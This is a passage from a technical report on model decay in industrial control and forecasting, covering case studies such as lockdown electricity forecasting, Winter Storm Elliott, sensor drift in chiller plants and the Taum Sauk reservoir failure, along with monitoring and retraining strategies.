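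Raising the share of carbon dioxide in the feed from 40% to 50% cut the methane's purity from 92.3% to 76.9%. The composition of the feed was not one of the network's inputs, so the network still predicted 92.3%, and running the optimizer again would have given the same settings.

Wear was slower and easier to underestimate. As the sorbent lost half its capacity, the network's prediction stayed at 92.67% while the true purity fell to 83.27%. Purity fell by only 0.9 percentage points as the sorbent lost the first 15% of its capacity, then by 2.1 points over the next 20% and 6.4 points over the final 15%, about seven times the initial rate. An owner who judged the need for maintenance by the first few months would have badly underestimated it.

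Retraining on 43 new samples from the changed plant solved the first problem, and the network's new settings gave a purity of 90.3%. The choice of data mattered more for the aging sorbent. A network trained on samples from a mixture of sorbent conditions tested well, but its settings led to a final purity of 88.6%, below the limit. Since the sorbent's condition was not an input either, the network had fitted a compromise between the different conditions. Training only on samples from the final condition gave 92.6%, but a real plant can't collect data from a state it hasn't reached, so engineers would need a good simulator and a good guess about the sorbent's future condition.

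This decay is unrealistically fast. The simulated sorbent lost half its capacity in 160 cycles, or about a day and a half. Rebello and colleagues also allowed up to 40 cycles for each sample, so collecting the 45 samples they attempted after the change of feed could take a real plant up to 16 days. However, the optimizer did not routinely correct for the gap between predicted and measured purity, and a plant that did would probably have coped better with both changes.

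In a simulated water-treatment plant, a stale model did less damage. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) used a learned model to block changes to the plant's computer network that might disturb its tanks. When the model was wrong about a pump's efficiency by 10%, the average squared tracking error rose from 0.048 to 0.089, and the plant left its safe range once in 50 runs. With several such errors combined, it left that range five times. The model screened network changes and did not run the process, so these figures are better evidence of how errors accumulate than of how a controller would fail.

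### How often industrial controllers fail

The most widely repeated figures on the decay of advanced control come from Shook's article. It sorts MPC applications into four groups:

- 25% fail within months of commissioning.
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25% keep delivering benefits, though reduced ones, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10% deliver increased benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

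Shook, then chief technical officer of Matrikon, argues in the article for software that monitors controllers, and promises a case study of one such product the following week. The article gives no source for the four percentages. They may be an honest summary of what Matrikon's engineers had seen, but companies tend to call in a monitoring firm when their controllers are working badly, so the controllers those engineers saw could be worse than average.

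Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020), by Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally, reports that where owners don't maintain their models, about 65% of advanced control projects are switched off in the second and third years. This figure is not independent of Shook's, because 65% is the sum of his first two groups and his article is one of the three sources cited, along with a private communication and a 2008 report by the consultancy ARC. The later article also changes the meaning slightly, since Shook's first 25% failed within months, not in the second or third year.

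Mayo and his co-authors had less commercial interest than Shook did. Mayo had spent 38 years in industry and was studying for a doctorate, Rhinehart was a retired academic and engineer, and Madihally was a professor. But they were promoting their own method for scheduling recalibration. They say performance declines very little at first and substantially later, which matches the shape of Rebello and colleagues' sorbent curve.

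Other numbers in Oil & Gas Journal are more encouraging. Shell reported that its advanced controllers were running 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants found 77%. Averages that high would be hard to get if two thirds of controllers were switched off for good within three years. Perhaps the surveys counted only controllers still officially in service, or the companies involved maintained theirs unusually well. Shook also describes controllers that are shut off and recommissioned several times, and adds that within five years there is often a new project much like the original.

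A controller can also achieve very little while running. Operators who distrust it often narrow the limits it can move within. If they lowered the reactor's limit from 85 °C to 80 °C, and the controller still aimed one degree below it, the clean plant would take 9.5 tonnes of feed instead of 12. The owner would lose a fifth of the output, even though the controller would still count as 100% in use.

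None of these figures isolates model decay. Shook's list of causes includes sticky valves, faulty analyzers and engineers who move to the next project leaving poor documentation, and he considers organization more important than technology. A controller that fails within months probably had a bad handover, because few heat exchangers foul that quickly. The industrial record supports a looser claim that many advanced controllers lose much of their value within a few years if nobody maintains them, and that an outdated model is one of several reasons.

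Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of learned controllers. The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi has run under AI for more than four years, but its engineers have revised the model at least once, and companies seldom publicize controllers they have switched off. A learned controller needs the same valves and sensors as MPC, so most of the causes on Shook's list should apply to it too.

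### Decay in other machine-learning models

The evidence is better on how learned models age in general. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types: a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They trained each on 32 datasets from weather records, hospitals, airports and the stock market, giving 128 model-dataset pairs.

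For each pairing they simulated 20,000 deployments. A computer picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later date. The measure of aging was

relative error = average squared error at the later date ÷ average squared error at deployment

If a model predicts hospital delays to within about 2 minutes when new and to within about 4 minutes nine months later, its relative error is 4, because the measure uses squared error, which quadruples when the error doubles.

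Models got worse with age in 91% of the pairings. Some declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then deteriorated abruptly. In one case, a neural network failed this way after a year of good performance, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Sometimes the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so a monthly average would have missed the problem. The sudden failures are more worrying because Vela and colleagues had deliberately chosen data without abrupt changes.

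The 91% is the share of pairings that got worse by any amount, not a failure rate for controllers, since none of the data came from plant control. The pairings also resemble one another, since 15 of the 32 data sets describe flight delays at American airports and 11 describe share prices. A plant has an advantage over both, because its physics stays the same while its equipment wears, and its controller can correct itself using a fresh reading every few seconds. The disadvantage is that a controller acts on its mistakes, whereas a bad forecast of a flight delay doesn't change the flight.

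Good performance in a model's first year is weak evidence that it will perform well in its second, and this is probably the result that applies most widely to other systems. Vela and colleagues also found that both too little and too much training data can cause problems. A neural network trained on three months of weather had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year, while a very long history includes more outdated data.

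### Forecasting French electricity demand in lockdown

Forecasting electricity demand is closer to industrial control, because grid operators use the forecasts to schedule power stations and can measure the error every day. In March 2020 the French lockdown closed businesses and kept people at home, and forecasts from models trained on earlier years suddenly became much less accurate.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how a demand-forecasting model failed during the lockdown and tested ways to recover. All three worked for EDF, the main French electricity provider. Their standard model adds up separate curves for inputs such as temperature and time of year, and also uses demand from a day and a week earlier. They had trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019.

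| Forecast | September to mid-March | First month of lockdown | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, unchanged | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adjusted continuously, no reset | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Adjusted continuously, reset at lockdown | Not applicable | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Corrected with Italian data only | Not applicable | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mixture of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

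The percentages are average errors. The standard model kept predicting too much demand, even though the previous day's demand was one of its inputs. It had learned, for example, that demand jumps from Sunday to Monday as businesses open. During lockdown, demand every day was more like a Saturday's, and that jump didn't happen.

The second and third rows use the same method, a Kalman filter, which leaves the curves alone and changes the weight on each as new data arrives. For a single weight on an input equal to 1, the rule is

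new weight = old weight + *P* ÷ (*P* + 1) × latest forecast error

where *P* is the uncertainty about the weight, relative to ordinary noise. Years of stable data make *P* small. At 0.01, a surprising day shifts the weight by only about 1% of the error, so the filter treats the start of a lockdown as noise. Obst and colleagues raised *P* sharply on the first day of lockdown. At a value of 1, the same surprise shifts the weight by half the error, and the forecasts recovered much faster.

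Choosing the day for the reset was easy because everyone knew when the lockdown began. In a plant, no one announces that a supplier has changed its process or that a pump has started to wear, so an automatic updating method can fail when it is needed.

Italy had locked down a week before France, so corrections learned from Italian demand improved the forecast on the first two days of the French lockdown, when there was almost no French data to learn from. They later made the forecast worse than no correction, because Italian demand recovered sooner. The mixture of forecasts gave the best result in the first month. One of the forecasts in it treated every day as a Saturday. That forecast was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09%, but it helped the mixture because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much.

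These results come from past data and use measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so real errors would have been somewhat larger. In practice, experts had to correct the forecasts by hand during the first weeks. Forecasts also got worse outside France. The California grid operator's overprediction of demand grew from 1.28% in April 2019 to 5.39% in April 2020, according to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

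*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), however, reports a random forest whose error stayed at 8.20% after an update on lockdown data. Adding data on how much people were moving around did help, because it gave the forecast an input related to the cause of the change. Similarly, measuring the carbon dioxide in the simulated gas plant's feed and training the network to use it might have avoided the problem there.

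Updating a model on data from an unusual period can also make it wrong once that period ends. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), a forecast of the general level of demand, made during lockdown for the year ahead, stayed too low for much of that year. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, warn that continuous updating can also make a controller lose what it learned earlier. They use statistical monitoring to update only when performance drops.

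### A storm too short to learn from

Forecasters had time to collect new data during the lockdown, but a winter storm can end before they have any. On December 23, 2022, temperatures in parts of the eastern United States fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours. PJM, which runs the grid there, had forecast a peak of 127,000 MW. S&P Global (2023) reports that demand was 8% higher, at roughly 140,500 MW, although the gap between those two figures is more than 10%. Either error is far above the 3% that grid operators usually aim for. PJM attributed it to extreme cold coinciding with a holiday and a weekend, a combination that was new to its model.

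People were checking the model's output. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes a weighted combination of several models, trained on three years of data, which staff adjust each day for known biases. Before the storm they raised the forecast from 124,600 MW to 127,000 MW, which was not nearly enough. Early on December 23, demand was running below the forecast. Staff concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day. Demand on December 24 then exceeded the forecast by 9%, so their experience of earlier holidays was no better a guide than the model's data.

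PJM did better in the next big test, a cold spell in January 2024, when its errors in forecasting the daily peak stayed within 3%, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Gerri* (2024). Energy Central reports that PJM had also added a variable for extreme cold to its long-term forecasts. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from an easier storm. Two years later, PJM overestimated demand instead. BOE Report (2026) says it predicted a record 148 GW for a Friday in January and cut that to about 142 GW later in the week.

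Routine retraining keeps a model up to date with new appliances and data centers, but a three-year training window also removes rare events after three years unless somebody decides to keep them. If PJM still uses such a window, the storm of December 2022 dropped out of its training data in December 2025.

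## Detecting decay and deciding when to retrain

A grid operator finds out within a day how far off its demand forecast was. It takes longer to notice that a controller has got worse, because feedback hides much of the decline and an expensive month may only have been a cold one. Engineers therefore compare the controller with a record of its own good performance. The full procedure has seven steps:

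1. Record a period in which the controller runs well.
2. Choose measures of performance and work out their normal range.
3. Set a threshold for how unusual they may become.
4. When they cross it, wait to see whether the breach lasts.
5. Find the cause.
6. Retune the controller, retrain its model, or switch it off.
7. Test the new version before it takes over.

Retuning changes how the controller acts on its predictions, such as how far it stays from a limit. Retraining changes the predictions themselves.

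### A record of good running

Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008) recommends measuring how much the key readings vary before and after a new controller takes over. Advanced control typically cuts the variation by about half, and the lower figure becomes the benchmark. Both authors worked for Matrikon, which sold monitoring software.

Suppose the standard deviation of a tank's level was 4% under the old controls and 2% under the new ones, and a year later it is 3%. The controller may have decayed, or it may be as good as ever and the feed less steady. A month with few disturbances can also hide a controller that has got worse. A distillation column that is short of cooling varies more in summer, so normal variation in July would look like a fault when compared with a record made in spring. The article favors measures that depend less on the size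 of the disturbances, such as how long the process takes to settle and how far it overshoots.

### Why uptime and prediction error mislead

Uptime is a poor measure of a controller's performance, because operators may have narrowed the limits it works within. In The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off*, an engineer recalls an oil refinery where the limits had become so narrow that the optimizer could not improve anything. It had been off for quite a while, and switching it back on would have raised its uptime without achieving anything.

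Oil & Gas Journal suggests tracking "effective utilization", which measures how much the controller can still adjust. In a simple version, a controller with six of its ten valves stuck at a limit would score 40%, even if it ran all month.

Prediction error can miss real problems and flag harmless ones. In the fouled reactor with the faulty thermometer, the predictions matched the readings perfectly while the true temperature was over the limit. But feedback can correct for a model that always predicts 1 °C too much, so a growing error may do no harm. The model with the smallest error may also not be the best one for control. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) reports that a model adjusted to produce better decisions performed about 9% better than the same model fitted to match the data. The test used weather and electricity prices from Trondheim, Norway, and scored comfort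 and savings.

Operating cost is an unreliable sign of decay because it rises with demand and fuel prices whatever the controller does. A controller can also save money by violating operating limits.

### Combining several measures

It helps to track several measures, but checking each one separately misses odd combinations. The Mahalanobis distance, T², puts them into a single number:

T² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

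Here *z* is the list of latest values and *μ* the list of their averages in the record of good running. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each measure normally varies and how they vary together. For two measures, each counted in standard deviations from its average, with correlation *ρ*, this becomes

T² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Take the fuel cost and heat demand of a heating plant, which normally rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.8. One day the cost is 1.5 standard deviations above average and demand is 1.5 below. Each would be unremarkable alone, since a measure strays that far about 13% of the time. Together they give

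T² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) ÷ 0.36 = 22.5

If the measures follow a bell curve, 95% of normal days have a T² below 5.99, and a value of 22.5 or more would occur by chance about once in 77,000 days. The plant is burning a lot of fuel but delivering little heat. If both measures had been 1.5 standard deviations above average, T² would have been 2.5, which is normal for a cold day.

T² rises as much on an unusually efficient day as on a wasteful one. Everything in the record also counts as normal, including a valve that was already leaking.

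### Three changes to a simulated heating network

Mallick and colleagues tested this method on a detailed simulation of a district heating network in which one station supplies hot water to five consumers. Every five minutes, an MPC sets the temperature of the outgoing water. It uses a neural network to predict six hours ahead and is designed to keep costs low within limits on temperature and flow.

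The record of good operation covered 35 days, during which daily demand varied randomly between 60% and 140% of a typical profile. For each 12-hour window, Mallick and colleagues calculated the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and total demand, giving eight measures of performance. They included demand because the normal cost depends on it.

With eight measures, the 95% threshold for T² is 15.51. Mallick and colleagues call this an "informed heuristic" because their measures don't strictly follow a bell curve. The 35-day record also seems short, with only 70 separate 12-hour windows for estimating eight averages and 36 variances and covariances. So the true rate of false alarms is probably above 5%.

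In each test, something changed after three days, and the software responded only after T² had stayed above the threshold for three more days. It first used reinforcement learning to adjust the controller's penalties and safety margins, without changing the neural network. If that stopped helping while T² was still too high, the software retrained the network on new data and removed the adjustments.

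| What changed | What restored good performance |
|---|---|
| Water left the station 1 °C colder than the controller requested | Adjusting the controller |
| Demand moved slightly outside the range the model had learned | Adjusting the controller |
| Demand moved much further outside that range | A new model |

In the first two cases, T² was consistently back below the threshold after day eight, about two days after the adjustments began. The controller now allowed smaller temperature swings, which slightly reduced efficiency.

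These simulations each have only one change, but a real plant would often have several at once. In the first case, water that leaves 1 °C too cold could also mean that the station is losing heat somewhere. Once the controller has adapted, T² returns to normal and nobody has a reason to look for the loss, so somebody should review each automatic adjustment, even a successful one.

### How long to wait

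At a 95% threshold, one normal window in twenty sets off an alarm. A month has 60 twelve-hour windows, so if they were independent, the owner would get about three false alarms a month. Retraining after each one would take a lot of unnecessary work and risk installing a worse model every time.

Requiring the breach to last three days greatly reduces false alarms. Three days is six windows in a row, and if the windows were independent, the chance of a false alarm in all six would be about one in 64 million. But a cold week affects all six in the same way, so the requirement filters out brief flukes much better than long spells of odd weather.

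Waiting also has a cost, which depends on how fast the plant is changing. In the simulated gas plant described earlier, Rebello and colleagues used a trigger that adds up the shortfall in purity over successive cycles:

total = sum of max(0, (reference purity − measured purity) ÷ reference purity)

Retraining is due when the total reaches 0.20, which takes 20 cycles at 1% below the reference or 40 cycles at 0.5%. With the aging sorbent, the total reached 0.20 after 47 cycles. Purity was still 91.8% then and would not have fallen below the 90% limit for about another 65 cycles.

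The trigger worked badly when the feed changed suddenly. Purity fell below the limit within two cycles, but the trigger was set to skip the first 15 cycles while the plant settled, and then required the breach to last for five cycles. Retraining began after 21 cycles, and purity had been below the limit in 20 of them. A plant therefore also needs to respond immediately when a measurement breaches a limit, whatever the slower monitoring shows.

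Good cycles don't reduce the total, so ordinary noise slowly builds up in it. If random variation alone causes an average shortfall of 0.1% per cycle, the trigger will go off after 200 cycles even if nothing is wrong.

### Finding the cause

Before retraining, engineers should check the valves, the sensors and the underlying PID loops, because retraining won't fix faults such as a sticky valve. If the equipment and loops are sound, either the disturbances or the plant has changed. Chemical Processing's *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based Control* describes software that distinguishes the two by running a cheap automated experiment on the plant and fitting a new model to the results. If the plant responds as it used to, the disturbances must have changed, and retuning should be enough. Otherwise, the controller needs a new model.

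On the reactor, the experiment could simply add half a tonne of feed per hour. The old model predicts that this will raise the temperature by 1 °C. A rise of 1.1 °C would reveal the fouling, while a rise of 1 °C would suggest a less steady feed or a new source of disturbance upstream.

Finding the bad model is much harder in a large controller. Oil & Gas Journal describes one for a crude oil column with 40 variables it can adjust, three measured disturbances and 94 variables to control. Pairing each adjustable variable or disturbance with each controlled variable gives up to 4,042 models that could be bad. Comparing the prediction error for each controlled variable with its error just after commissioning at least shows where to start. If the search will take weeks and the older controls would do better in the meantime, it makes sense to switch the controller off.

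Experiments also disturb production. Mallick and colleagues warn that collecting enough data for a new model may require disconnecting the system for a time. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) proposes correcting the existing model from routine operating records instead, to postpone the next round of tests, though the correction may be only partial.

### Schedule, trigger or continuous updating

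An owner can retrain on fixed dates, when monitoring raises an alarm, or continuously as data arrives.

| Strategy | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Retraining when nothing has changed | A change just after one retraining goes uncorrected until the next |
| Trigger | Building and tuning the monitoring | False alarms and missed slow changes |
| Continuous | Constant checking of data and model | Learning from faulty data and forgetting rare conditions |

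*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) makes the most extensive comparison, with 3,933 simulated runs. In each, a simple model sorted a stream of data into two classes, such as normal and malicious network traffic, and the correct answers changed partway through. The model could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The results below show its accuracy after the change on artificial data, when it was frozen between retrainings.

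| Strategy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Trigger on a high error rate | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Trigger on a statistical test | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining did better than the triggers on sudden and gradual changes, which triggers are meant to catch. The error-rate trigger used most of its allotted retrainings in response to noise. When retraining was quick, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before a sudden change and none after it. Slower retraining raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points because it could no longer go off so often. The statistical test triggered retraining too rarely and often missed gradual changes altogether. The triggers did slightly better than the schedule under alternating conditions, but the difference could be due to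 chance.

Dasari's other main result favors continuous updating. When the model adjusted itself after every example, adding any of the retraining strategies made no practical difference. But the model was given the correct answer immediately, whereas a plant may wait hours for a laboratory result. The model also only made predictions, so its mistakes couldn't affect the data it learned from next.

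Triggers have done better in other studies. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts how much computing capacity machines will need, a trigger led to about half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule. Forecasts improved for three of the machines, but the trigger seems to have missed some necessary retraining for another. *Semi-automated Thermal Envelope Model Setup for Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2023) found that updating a building's model on a trigger allowed about as good control as continuous estimation, with less computation.

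The cost of retraining may explain some of the disagreement. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, point out that a drift detector tests whether something has changed, not whether retraining is worth the money. They find that relying on detectors leads to retraining far too often when retraining is expensive. For most plants, retraining on a schedule, with extra retraining after a confirmed alarm, seems best, though Dasari suggests this combination without testing it.

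A retraining schedule also has to leave enough time to finish each retraining. In some of Dasari's runs, retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520 to complete, so the software skipped every other one. A plant that plans a new model every month but takes five weeks to train and test each one would have the same problem.

### Faulty data and forgotten winters

Suppose the reactor's thermometer sticks at 84 °C. The reading stays the same as the feed changes, so a model that updates continuously will gradually learn that feed has no effect on temperature. The controller needs the relationship between feed and temperature more than any other. BCOOLER's daily retraining could fail the same way. Retraining once a year on the same records would do similar damage, but an engineer would have more time to notice the stuck reading before the new model went live.

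Good data can also do harm if there is too much of one kind. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four angles, one after another. Two of the three algorithms quickly lost the first skill when training moved on to the second. The third kept it for longer because it kept training on stored experience, but its memory held only a million steps, and it forgot the skill as newer experience replaced the old. A method that protects the network's most important weights reduced one algorithm's forgetting score only from 0.90 to 0.76.

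A model trained on a fixed window, like the three years of data behind PJM's forecasts, forgets in the same way. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found that mixing stored examples into the new data greatly reduced forgetting when old and new conditions conflicted, but made little difference when the drift was mild. So it makes sense to keep a permanent file of data from cold spells, start-ups and unusual feeds. Someone has to maintain that file, because data from a cold spell before the plant replaced its heat exchanger also trains the model on how the old exchanger behaved.

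### How often to recalibrate

How often to recalibrate a conventional advanced controller is an economic question. According to *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* (2020), engineers gain little for their money if they recalibrate while the controller is still working well, but if they wait too long, the lost benefit exceeds the cost of the work.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose the benefit of a freshly calibrated controller declines steadily, so that after *t* months the plant is losing *a* × *t* dollars a month. If each recalibration costs *R* and takes place every *T* months, the average monthly cost is

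*R* ÷ *T* + *a* × *T* ÷ 2

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*R* ÷ *a*)

If recalibration costs $72,000 and the monthly loss grows by $4,000 each month, the best interval is six months, at an average cost of $24,000 a month. Recalibrating every three months or every twelve would cost $30,000 a month. An owner can therefore choose an interval half or twice as long as the best one and pay only a quarter more. This margin helps because nobody knows *a*, the rate at which the loss grows, very precisely.

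If the loss grew with the square of time but still reached $48,000 a month after a year, the best interval would be about seven months. The method in *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* lets owners choose the shape of the decline by their own criteria. A related dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, adds that recalibration costs change as a team gains experience. If experience cut the cost of recalibration from $72,000 to $50,000, the best interval would fall to five months.

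Cheap corrections should be more frequent for the same reason. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that retraining costs five times as much as a light correction to a model's output. If the benefits of both faded at the same rate, the formula would space retrainings about 2.2 times as far apart as corrections.

Many owners never do the calculation. The 2020 Control Global article on maintenance says that the case for buying advanced control usually leaves out recalibration, on the unstated assumption that the controller will stay "wondrously functional" for the life of the unit. When performance falls, there is no budget to restore it.

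### Testing, releasing and rolling back a new model

A newly retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, even if its error on test data is low. Rebello and colleagues retrained two networks for the aging sorbent, and one of them broke the purity limit. Its average purity error on test samples was 0.57 percentage points, barely more than the other network's 0.51. The test samples came from the same mixture of sorbent conditions as its training data, so they couldn't show how it would perform on fully aged sorbent. Test data should come from the conditions the model will run in next, with some rare ones added, and BCOOLER's one-setting tests are worth repeating for every new version.

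The next test can use old records. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) ran a controller in a simulated advisory mode on extensive industrial data and compared its performance with past operation. It also used the plant's history to limit what the controller could do. Testing on old records is safe and cheap, but it can't show the effects of actions that nobody took. Running the new model in live advisory mode beside the current one has the same limitation, though it does reveal missing inputs and strange recommendations.

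Even a good model can disrupt a plant when it is first used. Rebello and colleagues applied each new set of operating conditions all at once to see the plant's full response. After one of these changes, methane purity dropped to 74% and stayed below 90% for three cycles before settling at 92.2%. They say that a gradual change could limit such swings. An owner could first let the new model move settings only slightly from their current values, then widen the range.

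It may take months to tell whether the new version is better. If daily energy use varies by 10% for reasons unrelated to the controller, each version would have to run for about 90 days before a 3% saving could be clearly distinguished from chance. Comparing only days with similar weather and load, as in the BCOOLER trials, would shorten this considerably.

Until then, engineers should keep the old model, along with its limits, settings and list of inputs, so the plant can return to it. They should decide before the release what result would make them do so. One approach is never to replace the old model. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes software that reads shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, then applies a limited correction to the output of a model that engineers have already validated. If the records are unclear or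 the signals conflict, the software shrinks the correction or goes back to the original output.

Reverting to the old model helps only if it still fits the plant. After a permanent change of feed, the old model may be more dangerous than the new one, and the conventional fallback controller would be a better choice.

Comparing each new version only with the one it replaces lets small losses add up unnoticed. If every version is 3% worse than the last, which is too little to see in a month of noisy data, the tenth new version will be 26% worse than the original. Keeping the first record of good performance and comparing every version with that as well would reveal the decline.

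## Keeping sensors, records and software correct

Comparing a controller with its past performance works only if the sensor readings are right. A controller also needs a computer that keeps running and accurate records of the plant, such as which equipment is connected.

| What needs upkeep | How it fails | Warning signs | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Readings drift, stick or jump | Readings disagree with each other or with what the equipment is doing | Calibration and independent cross-checks |
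| Records | Software works from an outdated picture of the plant | Calculations don't match measurements, or a display stops changing | Automatic updates, and a check at the moment of use |
| Software | Clocks, disks, security or updates cause a failure | Disks fill up, programs crash repeatedly, patches are overdue | Tests, staged updates and a supplier who still answers |

In the best-documented failures, the part that failed was conventional automation with no learned model. Most of the lessons still apply to AI, because a learned controller uses the same kinds of sensors and computers.

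### Thermometers that drift and jump

In the cooling plants where DeepMind tested BCOOLER, each chiller has a thermometer at its outlet, and the chilled water flows into a shared pipe with its own thermometer. When only one chiller is running, its thermometer and the one in the shared pipe should read about the same. A small, steady difference can be harmless, since they are in slightly different places. Luo and colleagues plotted the two readings against each other and found that they didn't always agree, because the sensors had drifted. In one case, the relationship between the readings changed suddenly when somebody recalibrated the chillers' thermometers.

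BCOOLER compensated for one such error. The water in the shared pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, so setting that chiller to 45 °F gave a reading of 43 °F in the pipe, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F in the pipe.

But BCOOLER had learned only the difference between the two thermometers' readings, which couldn't show which thermometer was right. If the one in the shared pipe was reading 2 °F too low, the water was at 47 °F and over the limit.

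Adapting to a faulty sensor also makes repairing it riskier. Suppose a technician corrects the chiller's thermometer overnight. A setpoint of 47 °F now produces water at 47 °F, but the model still predicts 45 °F. Daily retraining would probably correct this slowly, because each day adds little to months of older data. Cleaning a heat exchanger causes a similar jump, because the chiller becomes more efficient at once. Plant staff should therefore log the date of every recalibration and cleaning. After a recalibration, engineers can shift the older readings by the size of the jump before retraining the model.

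Luo and colleagues also found missing readings, physically impossible ones, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the safety limits. They recalculated some of the bad data from other measurements and dropped the rest from the training set. A checklist from the first site made the work much quicker at the second.

During live control, the software filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings and caught many other faults automatically. Engineers found some faults only because they were watching closely, and others only when they investigated why BCOOLER had lost control of the plant. In an unattended plant, nobody would notice the faults that the engineers found by watching.

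### How the Taum Sauk reservoir overflowed

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir, then letting it run back down through turbines when demand is high. On December 14, 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir and its dam broke. The controls followed fixed rules and used no learned AI. The *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by investigators from FERC, the federal agency that regulates the dam, traces the failure step by step.

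The reservoir had no spillway, so its safety depended on the pumps stopping in time. The dam had settled unevenly, leaving one section of the concrete wall along its top lower than the rest. Operators controlled the pumps from another power station. Pressure sensors were supposed to stop the pumps in normal use, and two backup probes that detected water by touch were supposed to stop them in an emergency.

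1. In autumn 2004, the owner, AmerenUE, had the reservoir lined and replaced the level instruments. Contractors put three pressure sensors in one plastic pipe running down the inner slope, and attached the pipe to cables that were anchored only at the top and bottom.
2. On November 30, 2004, the lower backup probe shut down a unit. The next day an engineer added a 60-second delay to prevent false alarms. In February 2005 the engineer also changed the program so that both probes had to be wet to stop the pumps. Until then, either had been enough. Somebody also raised the probes, but nobody could later explain why.
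3. On September 25, 2005, wind drove waves over the wall. The backup probes gave no signal. Two days later, staff found that the water was higher than the reading, so they added 12 cm to the reading. They also dropped one of the three pressure sensors from the average because it disagreed with the other two.
4. In early October, staff found that the pipe had come loose and was bowing sideways. They lowered the level at which the pumps stopped by 61 cm and designed a stronger mounting. They had the parts by late November but had trouble booking a diver, and the latest plan was to do the repair in spring.
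5. On the night of December 13, the reading suddenly fell by 46 cm while both pumps were filling the reservoir. The pipe had probably moved again. No alarm sounded.
6. Early the next morning the water rose over the wall. It washed away the rock at the foot of the wall, and the dam gave way at about 5:15. The gap grew to about 200 m across, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes.

The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home, but nobody died. The operator at the other power station logged nothing unusual until 5:38.

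The readings were low because a pressure sensor measures the weight of the water above it. If the sensor moves up a meter, the calculated water level falls by a meter. The sideways bow pulled the sensors up the slope. FERC's team calculated that a bow of 5.3 m in a 36 m stretch takes up an extra 2.0 m of pipe. The slope drops 0.61 m for each meter along it, so the sensors would rise by

0.61 × 2.0 = 1.2 m

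The highest reading that morning was about 120 cm below the estimated true level. Lowering the stopping point by 61 cm had made up for only half of that difference.

The backup probes didn't share this error, and they worked when investigators tested them afterward. Their problem was where they hung.

| Level | Height relative to the lowest part of the wall |
|---|---|
| Normal stop for the last pump, before October 2005 | 30 cm below |
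| Lower backup probe, as designed | 30 cm below |
| Upper backup probe, as designed | 24 cm below |
| Lower backup probe, as found | 12 cm above |
| Upper backup probe, as found | 20 cm above |
| Highest water level (estimate) | 19–25 cm above |

The water reached the lower probe but either didn't reach the upper one or didn't keep it wet for a full minute, so the program never sent the stop signal. According to FERC, if either probe alone could still have triggered the signal, as in the original design, and the delay had been 10 seconds, the lower probe would have stopped the last pump and prevented at least 9 cm of the overflow. Even then, water would already have been running over the lowest part of the wall. The 60-second delay did much less harm than the other two changes, because one pump raises the reservoir by only about 2 cm a minute.

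In February 2005 a contractor lowered the probes into the water to confirm that the alarm worked. In September staff measured the probes at 18 and 10 cm below the top of the wall beside the instruments, but the wall was lower elsewhere. Neither check could show whether the probes would stop the pumps before a rising reservoir overflowed.

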